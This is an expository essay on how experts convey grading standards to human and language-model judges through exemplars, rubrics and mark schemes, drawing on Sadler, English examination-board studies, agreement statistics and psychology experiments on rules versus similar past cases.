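# Worked Examples and Written Criteria as Ways of Conveying Expert Standards to Judges

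## What examples and written criteria each tell a judge

Most people who grade essays, exam answers or reported online posts apply a standard that somebody else set. The expert who set it, perhaps a chief examiner or the author of a moderation policy, can grade only a small share of the items. Other people and, increasingly, language models grade the rest, so the expert has to convey the standard to them. In one afternoon, the expert could grade twenty items and share them with their scores, write a page of rules, or do some of each. Researchers on educational assessment have argued since at least the 1980s about what those other judges need, and people who build automatic graders face the same choice when they decide what to give a model.

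A judge is any person or language model that scores or compares work in the expert's place. To illustrate what a judge might receive, suppose a science test includes the three-mark question "Why does a puddle disappear on a warm day?" A student writes, "The sun heats it and the water goes up into the air," and the expert gives the answer 2 marks.

| Form | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Exemplar | The student's answer with its score of 2, perhaps with the reason: "Has the heat and where the water goes, but never mentions vapour" |
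| Few-shot demonstration | The same answer and score, inside a language model's prompt, ahead of the next answer to grade |
| Reference answer | "Heat from the sun turns the liquid water into vapour, which mixes with the air" |
| Criterion | "Explains that liquid water turns into vapour" |
| Rubric | One mark for the source of heat, one for the change to vapour, one for where the water goes; the student's answer earns the first and the third |

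An exemplar shows the judge what work at a given score looks like, but if the score isn't explained, the judge has to guess which features earned it. A reference answer, sometimes called a gold-standard answer, shows only what earns full marks, and it can bias a judge against correct answers that are expressed differently. A prompt, the text a language model reads before it responds, is called "zero-shot" if it contains no demonstrations. A criterion names one quality that work should have. A rubric is a set of criteria, often with a description of each score level, and examination boards call theirs a mark scheme. Content moderators also use precedents, which are past decisions retrieved because they resemble the new case.

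Pollitt et al. studied the examinations that pupils in England take at about 16. In *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment*, they write that a mark scheme should give students credit when, and only when, they show evidence of what the examiners want them to be able to do. A short rubric comes close to this for the puddle question, because a judge can check whether the answer mentions the vapour. Essays have few parts that a judge can check in that way, and most of the argument about examples and rules concerns work like essays.

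### Sadler's argument

Royce Sadler, an Australian education researcher, argued that neither words nor examples are enough on their own to convey a standard. He made this argument while working on school grading in Queensland, which abolished its external school-leaving examinations in 1970 and let schools grade their own students. In the 1980s the state wanted those grades to rest on stated standards instead of a student's rank among classmates, so teachers in different schools had to mean the same thing by the same grade. Sadler headed the unit that had to make this work, according to *スタンダード準拠評価論の成立と新たな展開* (石田 [Ishida], 2021), a Japanese history of his ideas.

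The unit's papers, in the Board of Secondary School Studies' *Review of school-based assessment (ROSBA)*, distinguish criteria from standards, which people often confuse. If a bicycle helmet must have an impact resistance of at least 75 units to earn an A grade, impact resistance is the criterion and 75 units is the standard, the level the helmet has to reach. Judging that a helmet that tests at 80 passes takes no taste or experience. Typing works in much the same way, since "70 words a minute with 95% accuracy" specifies both the qualities and the levels. But hardly anything an English teacher cares about can be measured in units.

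Sadler published the academic version of the argument in *Specifying and promulgating achievement standards* (1987) and summarised part of it in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989). The argument starts from the observation that teachers recognise a fine performance more easily than they can describe one. They keep their standards in their heads, and those standards shift with the batch of work they are judging. To share a standard with others, somebody has to write a description or collect exemplars, and each method has its own weakness.

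Written descriptions are limited by what Sadler called fuzzy criteria. A sharp criterion, such as correct spelling, is either met or not, whereas a fuzzy one, such as originality, varies continuously from none to a great deal. The word for a fuzzy criterion has no fixed meaning outside a context. Sadler's sample description of high-quality writing includes the phrase "the whole piece hangs together well", but a reader who has never seen the essays Sadler had in mind cannot know how well a piece must hang together to meet that description.

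Exemplars avoid that difficulty because they are concrete, but one exemplar cannot convey a standard. Two essays can deserve the same grade for quite different strengths, so a judge who has seen only one of them may mistake its particular strengths for requirements. With more criteria, there are more ways to reach a given level, so the expert needs more exemplars. Sadler collected more than 50 criteria for written composition from published sources, while the usual lists contain seven to ten. An expert cannot realistically provide examples of every combination, so judges have to learn to recognize what the examples have in common despite their superficial differences. Explanation can help them learn this faster.

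In the 1980s, Sadler's answer was to use both exemplars and written descriptions. His reasoning, which 石田 traces to his 1985 doctoral thesis, was that a description lets the expert manage with fewer exemplars, while the exemplars give the description's fuzzy words something to refer to. Sadler seems never to have been entirely comfortable with this answer. In 1982, before he took charge of the Queensland unit, he warned that the reform would probably fail because nobody could define fuzzy criteria in words.

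Two decades later, Sadler took a harder line in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), attacking the practice of announcing a fixed list of criteria, scoring each one separately and combining the scores by a formula. Any list is a sample from a larger pool of criteria, so it will miss important features of some works. Criteria also overlap in practice, and different teachers interpret the same criterion differently. Markers told him that some essays were brilliant overall without being outstanding on every criterion, while others scored well on every criterion but were still mediocre. In such cases, markers commonly adjusted the criterion scores until they added up to the grade they already thought the work deserved.

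The paper offers a good test of whether a list of criteria is complete. It is to look for, or invent, a work that is plainly outstanding but does not excel on every criterion, and then one that is strong on all of them but still not good. If both searches fail, the list covers what quality means for that task. The paper does not count how often real lists fail this test. Sadler's cases come from conversations with academics. They show that the mismatch happens but not whether it affects one essay in five or one in five hundred, which matters a great deal to an expert deciding how to spend an afternoon.

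By 2014, according to 石田, Sadler had also rejected his own earlier remedy of attaching exemplars to descriptions. A level description lists the general features of a whole class of works, so it never quite fits the exemplar beside it and may omit the feature that decided that exemplar's grade. He proposed starting from the works instead. Each exemplar would come with an explanation that used whatever criteria mattered for that work, and a set of these pairs would define the level. Judges would check their judgments against the set from time to time.

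石田 reasonably objects that a file of annotated essays is much less portable than a page of rules and harder for outsiders to consult, and that Sadler gives too little support for his confidence that exemplars can align teachers' judgments so precisely. Greatorex (2000), in *Is the glass half full or half empty?*, a paper from a Cambridge examination board, allowed that qualifying words can make grade descriptions vague, but suggested that these words may still carry meaning within a community of examiners. If that is right, Sadler's argument is much stronger when the judges are strangers to the expert than when they have marked together for years.

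### Three essays and two explanations

An invented example illustrates the two weaknesses. An expert scores essays from 1 to 6 and gives a judge three of them with their scores but no reasons. The first essay has 300 words and scores 2, the second has 600 words and scores 4, and the third has 900 words and scores 6. Each is also better argued than the one before.

When the longer essays among three scored examples also have better arguments, a judge can explain all three scores by either length or quality of argument. The two explanations lead to different scores for a fourth essay that repeats one assertion for 900 words. A judge who rewards length gives it a 6, while one who rewards argument gives it a 2. The judge who rewards length is overfitting to the examples, which means treating an incidental feature of them as part of the standard. Anchoring is a different error, in which a score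 or example that the judge saw earlier pulls later scores toward it by more than the work justifies. Even a judge who understands that length is irrelevant can score an essay too close to 6 after reading one that received a 6.

The expert could fix the set by adding a short, well-argued essay with a score of 6. That would rule out length as the reason for the higher scores, but the higher-scoring essays in the original three may also have better spelling or quote more statistics. Ruling out each of these would take another counterexample, which is more work than writing one sentence of explanation.

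Suppose the expert instead writes the criterion "argues persuasively". Judges now know that they aren't scoring length, but they don't know how persuasive an essay must be to earn a 4. One judge gives a 4 to any essay that makes a reasonable case for its view, while another also expects it to answer the obvious objection. Writing "generally persuasive" beside the 4 and "highly persuasive" beside the 6 mostly shifts the disagreement to what "generally" and "highly" mean. The two judges could rank a hundred essays in the same order and still differ by a point on every one.

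This suggests that examples and criteria tend to lead to different errors. Judges given only examples may look for the wrong quality and so rank the essays in the wrong order, while judges given only criteria may look for the right quality but set the wrong level for each score. This is only a tendency, since two judges can also take "persuasive" to mean different qualities, and three exemplars can leave judges quite unsure what a 3 or a 5 looks like.

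### Measuring how much of the standard gets across

Transfer is how well judges apply the expert's standard to work they have not seen before. An experimenter measures it by having the expert and the judges score the same new items, then calculating how well their scores agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which the scores match.

Percentages flatter judges when one verdict is common. Suppose that an expert passes 80 of 100 essays and fails 20. A judge also passes 80, and the verdicts fall out like this (the numbers are invented):

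| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 10 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 10 |

The two agree on 80 essays, or 80%. But a second judge who passed everything without reading a word would also agree with the expert 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

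For the first judge, chance agreement is the probability that both would pass an essay or both would fail it if their verdicts were unrelated, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. For the judge who passes everything, chance agreement is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.80, so kappa is zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance.

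Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts. If the expert and the judge had each passed 50 of the 100 essays and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.6. Kappas from different sets of essays are therefore hard to compare. On a scale with several points, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones. In the quadratic version, a miss of two points counts four times as much as a miss of one. A constant difference in level does not affect a correlation, so a judge who scores every essay one point above the expert has a perfect correlation with the expert but 0% exact agreement.

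Whether judges agree with the expert or only with one another matters as much as the agreement statistic. If three judges all learn from the invented essays that length earns marks, they will agree with one another almost perfectly and still get the expert's standard wrong. Sadler pointed out in 1989 that judgments can be consistent across judges and still be off-target. In 2009, Sadler noted that research comparing scoring by separate criteria with scoring the work as a whole had focused mainly on scorer reliability, the consistency of grades between teachers or by one teacher on two occasions. High reliability shows that a method leads judges to give similar grades, but those grades may still be wrong.

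The expert's own consistency also limits what a judge's agreement with the expert can show. Teachers grade more or less severely depending on the order in which they read, and the quality of one piece affects the score of the next. If an expert regrades the same essays and matches the first set of scores 85% of the time, a judge who matches that first set 83% of the time has probably learned nearly all there is to learn.

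### What a fair comparison holds constant

Suppose an experimenter gives exemplars to one group of judges and a rubric to another. The experimenter can attribute a difference in the groups' levels of agreement to the form of the material only if the groups are alike in other respects, four of which matter most.

- The expert information supplied. Twenty exemplars with a paragraph of reasons each contain a good deal of rubric, and a rubric that an expert wrote after studying two hundred scripts contains more of the expert's experience than three bare scores do. Adding exemplars to a rubric tests whether extra material helps, which is a different question from whether exemplars beat rules.
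- The reading time. Ten essays take far longer to read than one page of criteria. Judges who get both may do better because they spent an hour longer thinking about the task. With a language model, the nearest equivalent is the length of the prompt.
- The feedback. A judge who scores practice items and then sees the expert's scores has received exemplars, whatever the experimenter calls the condition. If only one group gets such corrections, the corrections may explain the result.
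- The source of the labels used as truth. If the "correct" scores come from people who worked with the rubric, the rubric group starts with an advantage, because it is learning the procedure that produced the answers. Scores that an expert gave on overall impression may favour exemplars for the same reason. Sadler observed that for work of this kind there is often no independent way to confirm a judgment, and the last appeal is to another judgment. An experimenter cannot escape that, but can choose one set of expert scores before the experiment starts and test both groups against it.

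## Examination markers in England: adding scored scripts to a mark scheme

At examination boards in England, a principal examiner writes each paper and its provisional mark scheme, and in large examinations team leaders each supervise a group of assistant examiners. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, describe a system that treats a mark as truer the more senior the marker. This makes the boards convenient for studying how experts convey a standard, because it is clear whose standard the markers are meant to apply.

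The boards call the process standardisation. After pupils sit the examination, the principal examiner finalises the mark scheme and explains it to the team leaders. Assistant examiners practise on some scripts (each is one pupil's written answers), then attend a co-ordination meeting, where they mark more scripts together and learn what marks the principal examiner gave. Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019) explain in *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes* that each examiner then marks a sample at home. A senior examiner checks the sample and may ask for another before letting the examiner go on to live marking. By then the examiner has had a mark scheme, example scripts with reasons for their marks, and corrections to their own marking, so the results of live marking can't show which of the three conveyed the standard.

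Mark schemes for essays are usually levels-based, meaning that they divide the available marks into bands and describe the kind of answer that belongs in each. For example, a band might cover 11 to 15 marks and read "explains several causes, with some supporting detail". The examiner picks the description that fits an answer best and then chooses a mark from that band. Strengths can make up for weaknesses, so an answer need not match every phrase in the description.

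Exam boards continue to check examiners' marking after standardisation. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* describes a "tolerance", a range around the principal examiner's mark within which an examiner's marks should fall. Boards also use seed scripts, which already have a definitive mark hidden from the marker. Both checks assume that the senior examiners' marks are right, and *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* states this assumption explicitly.

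Some checks probably overstate how well markers have learned the standard, because the senior examiner re-marks a script with the first mark in view. Meadows and Billington describe a 1979 experiment in which Murphy asked experienced examiners to re-mark some scripts with the earlier marks and comments still on them and others without. The correlations between markers were around 0.95 with the marks visible and about 0.85 without them. Wilmut found in 1984 that removing the marks made no difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But when a Welsh board had senior examiners re-mark scripts in 2004 without seeing the assistants' marks, the two sets of marks differed more than in earlier years, even though the paper was fairly straightforward.

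### Two experiments on exemplars and meetings

In 1995 the education researcher Alison Wolf argued that examples of candidates' work convey a standard better than written descriptions do, and that assessors need to discuss the examples with one another. She also noted that little research had tested the role of examples. *What makes marking reliable?* (Baird, Greatorex and Bell, 2004) reports two experiments on this question with examiners for the GCSE, an exam taken at about age 16.

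The first experiment, reported in *Tools for the trade* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002), used examiners of one English paper, all of whom had the mark scheme. One group received no exemplars. Two others received scripts that the principal examiner had marked, with feedback on why each script had earned its mark. One of these groups received scripts from the middle of the mark range for a level, and the other received scripts with the lowest marks in the level.

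The researchers measured accuracy as the absolute difference between an examiner's mark and the principal examiner's. The three groups did not differ significantly, though according to Meadows and Billington, the examiners without exemplars were the most accurate. This result is poor evidence that exemplars reduce accuracy, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

In the second experiment, Baird, Greatorex and Bell gave 45 assistant examiners in History both a mark scheme and exemplar scripts. The examiners marked a small sample of scripts and then split into three groups. One group had a meeting where the principal examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme, another had a meeting where the examiners decided by consensus, and the third had no meeting. All three groups then marked a second sample, and again they did not differ significantly.

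The History experiment measured only how consistent the examiners were with one another, so the whole group could have moved closer to the principal examiner's marks without the result showing it.

The History experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose the 45 examiners were split about evenly between meeting and no meeting, and the outcome was each examiner's typical error. The meeting would then have had to improve marking by about 0.85 standard deviations to have a four-in-five chance of producing a statistically significant result. An improvement that large would make the average examiner who attended more accurate than about 80% of those who didn't. Using the first sample of scripts as a baseline would make smaller effects detectable, but probably not small ones.

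An improvement of half a standard deviation would still be well worth having. To detect it with the same four-in-five chance, an experiment needs about 63 examiners in each group, or around 190 in total for a three-group design like the English one. Smaller experiments can rule out large effects from exemplars or meetings, but they can't show that there is no effect. The marks in both experiments were also raw, whereas in live examinations the boards monitor examiners and can adjust the marks of anyone who is consistently severe or lenient.

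### Where an exemplar sits in its band

In the English experiment, exemplars had one detectable effect. Examiners who received scripts from the middle of a level's mark range marked more severely than both those who received lowest-mark scripts and those who received none.

This is compatible with the finding on accuracy because the two results use different measures. An examiner who gives one essay 3 marks too many and another 3 too few has an average absolute error of 3 and an average signed error of zero. An examiner who gives both essays 3 marks too few has the same average absolute error, but an average signed error of −3. A group can therefore become stricter while the average size of its errors stays much the same.

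Baird, Greatorex and Bell suggest that examiners mistook the central scripts for borderline ones because they are used to thinking about the boundaries between bands. Suppose a band runs from 11 to 15 marks and its central exemplar has 13. An examiner who takes that exemplar as the weakest work in the band will mark a slightly weaker essay down to 10, although the principal examiner would have given it 12. The same assumption about an 11-mark exemplar would cause no error, because that script is at the bottom of the band.

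The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. If it is right, examiners misread the example scripts despite having the marks and reasons in front of them, so showing the score was not enough to tell them how to use the example. Anchoring can't easily account for the result. Central scripts have higher marks than scripts at the bottom of the band, so a simple pull toward the exemplars' marks would have made examiners given central scripts more generous.

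The researchers recommend exemplars that cover the range of achievement within each band. This requires finding and reading more scripts. An expert who can supply only one script per band could at least say whether it is typical or borderline. The experiment did not test either remedy.

### What the examiners believed

After the History experiment, Greatorex, Baird and Bell asked the examiners how useful each part of standardisation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty-five of the 45 replied. The table shows their average ratings.

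| | All | No meeting | Principal examiner decided | Consensus meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark scheme | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Co-ordination meeting | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Exemplar scripts | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Discussion with other examiners | 5.2 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

Examiners rated the mark scheme and the meeting significantly above exemplar scripts and discussion. Twenty-two called the mark scheme essential, and eighteen said the same of the meeting. Their comments make these ratings harder to interpret, because they did not think of the parts as separate. Ten valued the meeting because the group marked and discussed example scripts there, and thirteen wanted the mark scheme to be clear and to contain examples of possible answers. One said it took a meeting to establish what counts as explanation rather than description, which is the kind of fuzzy boundary that worried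 Sadler.

The examiners were confident in meetings, although those who went without one in the experiment marked about as consistently as those who had one. The group without a meeting even gave meetings the highest average rating, but not by a statistically significant margin. The only significant difference between groups was that examiners without a meeting valued discussion more than those whose meeting the principal examiner had controlled. The researchers made twelve such comparisons, so this result could easily be due to chance.

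The examiners may have been right, with the benefit too small for the experiment to detect. They may also have valued meetings for other reasons, since some mentioned confidence and a sense of belonging to a team. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review by AlphaPlus for the examinations regulator Ofqual, cites at least one study in which the markers who benefited from training disliked it, while those who liked it did not improve. I would therefore give the ratings little weight as evidence of accuracy.

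 AlphaPlus suggests that the better case for meetings is that they keep teachers involved in the examination system.

### Feedback, ranking and invented scripts

Greatorex and Bell then tested separate stages of standardisation in an experiment published in 2008. *Thinking about making the right mark*, which reanalyses their data, describes how they compared three procedures for training experienced examiners of AS-level biology, a course that pupils take after their GCSEs. The procedures were a meeting, personal feedback and feedback written in advance, and each examiner went through two of them. Most combinations reduced the size of marking errors. But the groups differed in reliability before the training began, so the experiment could not establish which procedure worked best.

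Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues conclude from this and later studies that meetings alone do little to improve accuracy and that boards should combine them with feedback, as trainers of raters in other professions do. They also report that feedback is equally reliable in its effect on marking whether it is personal or prewritten, and whether it is immediate or delayed until a later round. If so, an expert may not need to comment on each judge's mistakes, since one set of marked scripts with written reasons could serve everybody.

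Their own experiment came closer to replacing descriptions with examples. The psychologist Donald Laming had concluded that people are better at comparing two things than at judging one alone, so the examination board OCR proposed that examiners rank essays from best to worst before marking them. In the traditional condition, examiners used the normal mark scheme with its level descriptions. In the ranking condition, they used a brief account of the qualities of good work instead, and could see the marks given to the ten essays they had discussed at their meeting.

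Ten examiners who had not marked this AS History paper in a live examination took part. Each went through both procedures, with a different essay question for each, and marked 50 essays after each. Half used the traditional procedure on the first question and ranking on the second, and the others did the reverse.

Examiners marked more accurately after traditional standardisation than after ranking. On essays worth 50 marks, their marks differed from the principal examiner's by an average of 3.8 after the traditional procedure and 4.3 after ranking (p = 0.002). They were too severe under both, by 1.6 marks after the traditional procedure and 2.5 after ranking. The procedures differed less in how closely examiners agreed with one another. Examiners' average distance from the group mean was 2.7 marks after the traditional procedure and 3.0 after ranking, and this difference was not statistically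 significant once the researchers allowed for the different spread of marks under the two schemes.

Half a mark in 50 is a small difference, but this design could detect it with only ten examiners because each served as their own control. The p-value is probably too low, because the analysis allowed for some examiners being more accurate than others but not for some adapting to ranking better than others, and ten people are too few to average out this variation. The examiners also knew the traditional procedure better. Nine of the ten found ranking slower, partly because they had to keep rereading essays to compare them.

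The researchers found no clear sign that examiners were most accurate on new essays close in quality to one of the ten scored essays. One would expect this pattern if the scored essays had worked as reference points. There were some indications that ranking improved agreement on the best essays for one question and the weakest for the other. Levels-based marking tends to be least reliable at these extremes, so ranking might still be useful for unusually good or bad work.

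The result does not count against every method that relies on comparison. In comparative judgement, many judges decide which of two scripts is better, and a statistical model turns their decisions into a rank order. Ofqual's *Marking reliability studies 2017* identified no method as definitively better at producing a reliable rank order, and left room for further work on alternatives to marking. But Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues cite evidence that the strength of comparative judgement comes more from the number of judgements and the statistical model, both of which are missing when an examiner ranks essays alone, than from the act of comparing.

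Any method that uses exemplars also depends on finding suitable ones. Boards have little time to search real scripts between the examination and the start of marking, and the search often fails to find the full range of answers. Vijayathasan, Pinot de Moira and Stringer (2016), in *Judging the efficacy of artificial exemplar material*, investigated whether the principal examiner could write the exemplars instead. They compared answers the principal examiner wrote before the examination, answers written after it, exemplars chosen from real scripts in the usual way, and real scripts picked at random.

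The four kinds of script did not differ in perceived quality, though the random ones may have been harder to judge. This removes one objection to artificial exemplars, but the study did not test whether markers who train on them mark better, which is the paper's recommended next step. Artificial exemplars are attractive because a principal examiner could write exactly the cases a judge needs, such as a short answer that deserves full marks or one that only just reaches a band. But invented answers may be tidier than real ones. If random scripts are harder to judge, practice on tidy exemplars may leave markers unprepared for many of the scripts they will mark.

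AlphaPlus describes one experiment in which the choice of exemplars clearly mattered. Xi and Mollaun trained raters who spoke English and at least one Indian language to score a spoken English test. One group trained with more samples from speakers of Indian languages, and that group's marking improved significantly. Because both groups had exemplars, the experiment did not test whether using them helps, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that exemplars have no effect on trained raters.

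### Markers who already share the standard

The History examiners in the 2004 study had marked a different paper from the same examination the summer before, and Meadows and Billington report that they had between 2 and 15 years' experience of other papers. Baird, Greatorex and Bell suggest that the examiners already shared a standard and needed only the mark scheme to apply it to a new paper. Greatorex had earlier used the same idea to defend vague grade descriptions.

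On this account, every group in the experiments had, in effect, already seen exemplars. An examiner who has marked for several years has read many scripts and discussed some of them with senior colleagues, so a few more scripts, or another meeting, would add little. The experiments would then measure how much extra examples help people who already have both rules and experience.

Several findings support this reply. Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues report that standardisation helps new and less experienced examiners most and has little or no effect on the accuracy of experienced ones. A 1967 experiment by Follman and Anderson, which Meadows and Billington review, shows that people with a common background can agree closely without shared criteria. Five groups of five people graded the same essays, each group using a different method. The members of one group used whatever criteria they each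 liked and still agreed with one another at 0.95. Nearly all the participants were studying to teach English, and the researchers thought that a rating system would matter more among people with less similar training. The group's agreement doesn't show that an expert would have given the same grades.

Other evidence suggests that experience is not the whole explanation. Black found in 1962 that 19 examiners gave the same English essay anything from 24% to 54%, ten days after a briefing and in the middle of their official marking. Meadows and Billington (2010), in *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, had 97 GCSE English examiners mark 199 part-scripts alongside 81 trainee English teachers and 181 undergraduates. Overall, the groups were equally accurate, although the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates. Years of marking therefore can't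 have been essential to accuracy in this study, but Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues caution that the questions called for short or medium-length answers, so the finding may not extend to essays.

The mark scheme alone may convey much of the standard. In another study that Meadows and Billington review, twelve trainee examiners for an English language test scored eight scripts before training, and their scores were already closer to the standard than one might have expected. Furneaux and Rignall, who ran the study, credited the detailed band descriptions and perhaps the trainees' similar professional backgrounds. Baird, Greatorex and Bell also considered whether their History questions might have happened to produce answers unusually close to the level descriptions, which would have left little for exemplars to clarify.

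Markers may also neglect exemplars when they have written rules. AlphaPlus reports on a mark scheme for English tests at age 14 that included assessment objectives, illustrative content, descriptions of performance and exemplar answers. Markers relied mainly on the descriptions, checked them against the exemplars only occasionally, and remained unclear about several key issues. An experiment that adds exemplars to a mark scheme can therefore find no benefit because markers hardly consult them.

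None of these experiments gave markers scored scripts without written criteria. Even the ranking procedure kept a brief description of good work, and it also changed the marking method. To compare examples with written criteria directly, a board would have to recruit people who had never applied its standard, give some of them only the mark scheme and others only scored scripts, and compare both groups' marks on new essays with the principal examiner's.

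## Judges who know the rule but follow a similar past case

Essay mark schemes are vague enough that an examiner who relies on a remembered script may be acting sensibly. To test whether people rely on past cases even when they don't need to, psychologists gave them a rule that left nothing to interpret. In experiments of this kind, published in 1991 as *Specializing the operation of an explicit rule*, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks had participants sort drawings of imaginary animals into two categories, Builders and Diggers.

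### The spotted animal

In one version of the rule, an animal is a Builder if it has at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Every other animal is a Digger. The animals also varied in neck and tail length, which did not affect the answer. Participants practised the rule on eight animals and then classified eight new ones. Each new animal differed from one of the practice animals only in whether it had spots.

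Changing the spots changed the correct answer for half of the new animals. The pair below comes from Thibaut and Gelaes's version of the experiment, reported in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (2006).

| | Practice animal | New animal |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | Six | Six |
| Body | Round | Round |
| Spots | No | Yes |
| Neck | Short | Short |
| Tail | Long | Long |
| Builder features | 1 | 2 |
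| Correct answer | Digger | Builder |

A participant who applies the rule to the new animal counts the six legs and the spots but not the round body, and answers "Builder". A participant reminded of the practice animal sees that four of the five features match, remembers that the answer was "Digger" and gives it again. If both animals had angular bodies, both would be Builders, and the reminder would lead to the right answer.

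Allen and Brooks found that participants were faster, more accurate or both when the new animal belonged to the same category as its twin than when it belonged to a different one. The rule works equally well on both kinds of animal, so participants who used only the rule should have done equally well on both. In *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, a doctoral thesis on the same line of research, Allen (1990) reports that participants got some of the misleading animals right and usually noticed their mistakes immediately. They hadn't abandoned the rule, and Allen suggests that they may have used it to monitor their answers.

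### How large the effect is

Thibaut and Gelaes suspected that part of the difference was unrelated to memory. Changing an animal's spots changes its category only if its legs and body point to different categories. Someone who checks the legs, then the body, then the spots therefore needs all three checks for every misleading animal, but only two for every helpful one. The helpful animals also include the easiest ones, which have all three features of their category. People might thus be slower on the misleading animals even if they had never seen the twins.

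To remove this problem, the researchers changed the order of the features in the rule and compared only animals that needed all three checks. Students saw each practice animal five times and learned after each answer whether they were right. The rule stayed in view on a sheet of paper throughout. In the first experiment, the new animals differed from their twins in their spots, as before. In the second, they differed in body shape. Ten other students had mostly judged that animals looked more alike when they differed in body shape than when they differed in spots.

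| | Errors when twin has same category | Errors when twin has opposite category | Time when twin has same category | Time when twin has opposite category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots changed | 6% | 10% | 1.52 s | 1.58 s |
| Body shape changed | 3% | 45% | 1.64 s | 2.27 s |

The differences in the first row were not statistically significant, but those in the second were. The 45% represents 18 wrong answers out of 40, from 20 students who classified two animals each, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. It is still remarkably high for people who had the rule in front of them and had misclassified only 10% of the twins during practice. The times cover correct answers only, so the resemblance seems to have slowed students by about six-tenths of a second even when they overcame it.

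The first experiment had 24 students, enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points in errors about 85% of the time, but it could easily have missed a real difference of 4 points. Another experiment suggests that the order of checking doesn't explain all of the original result. In 1993 Regehr and Brooks ran a version in which the new animals had different spots, necks and tails. The rule took the same number of steps as before, but the difference between helpful and misleading animals disappeared, as one would expect if resemblance had caused the difference.

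The effect therefore seems strong for very close matches and weakens quickly as similarity decreases. An animal that shared four of five features with its twin sometimes did not produce the effect.

### Resemblance that the rule ignores

Participants who paid attention to resemblance in these experiments had some reason to do so. There are 32 possible animals, and changing one feature of an animal leaves its category the same 70% of the time. Neck and tail never matter, and each of the other three features matters only when the remaining two point to different categories, which is half the time. Judging an animal by one that differs in a single feature is therefore fairly accurate in general, but it was less accurate in the experiments because the experimenters chose test animals for which it failed half the time.

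In the four experiments of *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010) gave people perfect rules and varied the resemblance between old and new items only through features that the rules ignored. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, built a computer model of two of these experiments. They describe the rule in those two as a list of three required features, such as an upside-down triangle at the sides, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. Participants saw 12 items that satisfied the rule, three times each, and then classified 96 new items.

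Resemblance still affected both errors and response times, even though attending to it made performance worse. This is a very pure case of overfitting to examples, because the participants knew exactly which features counted and other features influenced them anyway. But the effect was much smaller than in the second animal experiment. In one of the four studies, it was around 5% in errors.

Hahn and colleagues conclude that people can't consciously control the influence of similar past cases. But when Allen changed the rule so that past experience contradicted it for nearly all the animals, participants could control how far they relied on similarity, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of that conclusion. Perhaps people can rely less on past cases once these are obviously misleading, but can't ignore them completely. They may also not know that past cases are influencing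 them. In another of Allen's experiments, participants who tried hard to be accurate and took much longer to answer still did worse on the misleading animals. When he asked what had caused their errors, fewer than half considered similarity to earlier animals. An expert therefore can't find out whether exemplars are misleading judges just by asking the judges.

### When following an earlier case helps

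Copying the verdict on a similar past case is better than applying the rule if similar cases deserve the same verdict more often than the judge applies the rule correctly. Suppose near-identical essays deserve the same grade 80% of the time. A new marker who gets 65% of grades right from a vague rubric would do better by copying, but a marker who gets 95% right from a precise rubric would do worse. Allen found this pattern with the animals. Memory of earlier cases helped participants if the rule was not perfectly predictive.

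Medicine is closer to the first situation, because textbook descriptions of a disease rarely settle every case. *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) reports three experiments in which general practitioners and medical residents diagnosed skin disorders. Seeing a case earlier helped the doctors diagnose a similar one later. It helped less when the later case was the same disorder but looked different, so the benefit didn't come only from having the disorder in mind. The doctors also hadn't just forgotten the disorder's name in the dissimilar cases, because the correct diagnosis was always among the options they chose from.

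Doctors still did better on similar cases when two weeks passed between the first case and the test. Some doctors gave a quick first impression and others had to argue for alternative diagnoses before choosing, but Brooks and colleagues found no sign that this changed the effect of similarity. In this comparison the similar case had the same diagnosis as the earlier one, so relying on resemblance helped. The same habit would presumably mislead a doctor who met a different disease with the same appearance.

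The benefit of similar cases may depend on what else the judge knows. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2001) tested 12 medical students who had not yet started clinical training. The students did better when they relied on similarity to earlier cases, especially on atypical cases, whereas residents did better with an analytic strategy. The sample of students is very small, but the result makes sense because beginners have the least reliable grasp of the rules. Young (2009) also describes similarity as an adaptive strategy for learners, and found that it influenced people even while they were applying a diagnostic rule.

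When an expert chooses exemplars, the main risk comes from answers that look alike but deserve different scores, as many answers to the puddle question do. "The sun heats it and the water goes up into the air" earns 2 marks, while "The sun heats it and the water goes up into the air as vapour" earns 3. A marker who has just studied the first answer may give the second one 2 marks as well, even though the mark scheme is clear about vapour. The expert could show both answers together and point out the two words that earn the extra mark, so that the marker has a similar example for each score. None of these experiments tested whether this works.

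This error is more like a language model copying the score of an essay in its prompt. It differs from mistaking a mid-band script for a borderline one, which the GCSE English examiners may have done.

### Examples that crowd workers imitate

Examples can also shape what people write. Researchers often build datasets for testing language software by paying crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to write questions or sentences. The instructions usually include a few examples. When the resulting dataset repeats the same patterns, researchers have tended to blame the workers' habits.

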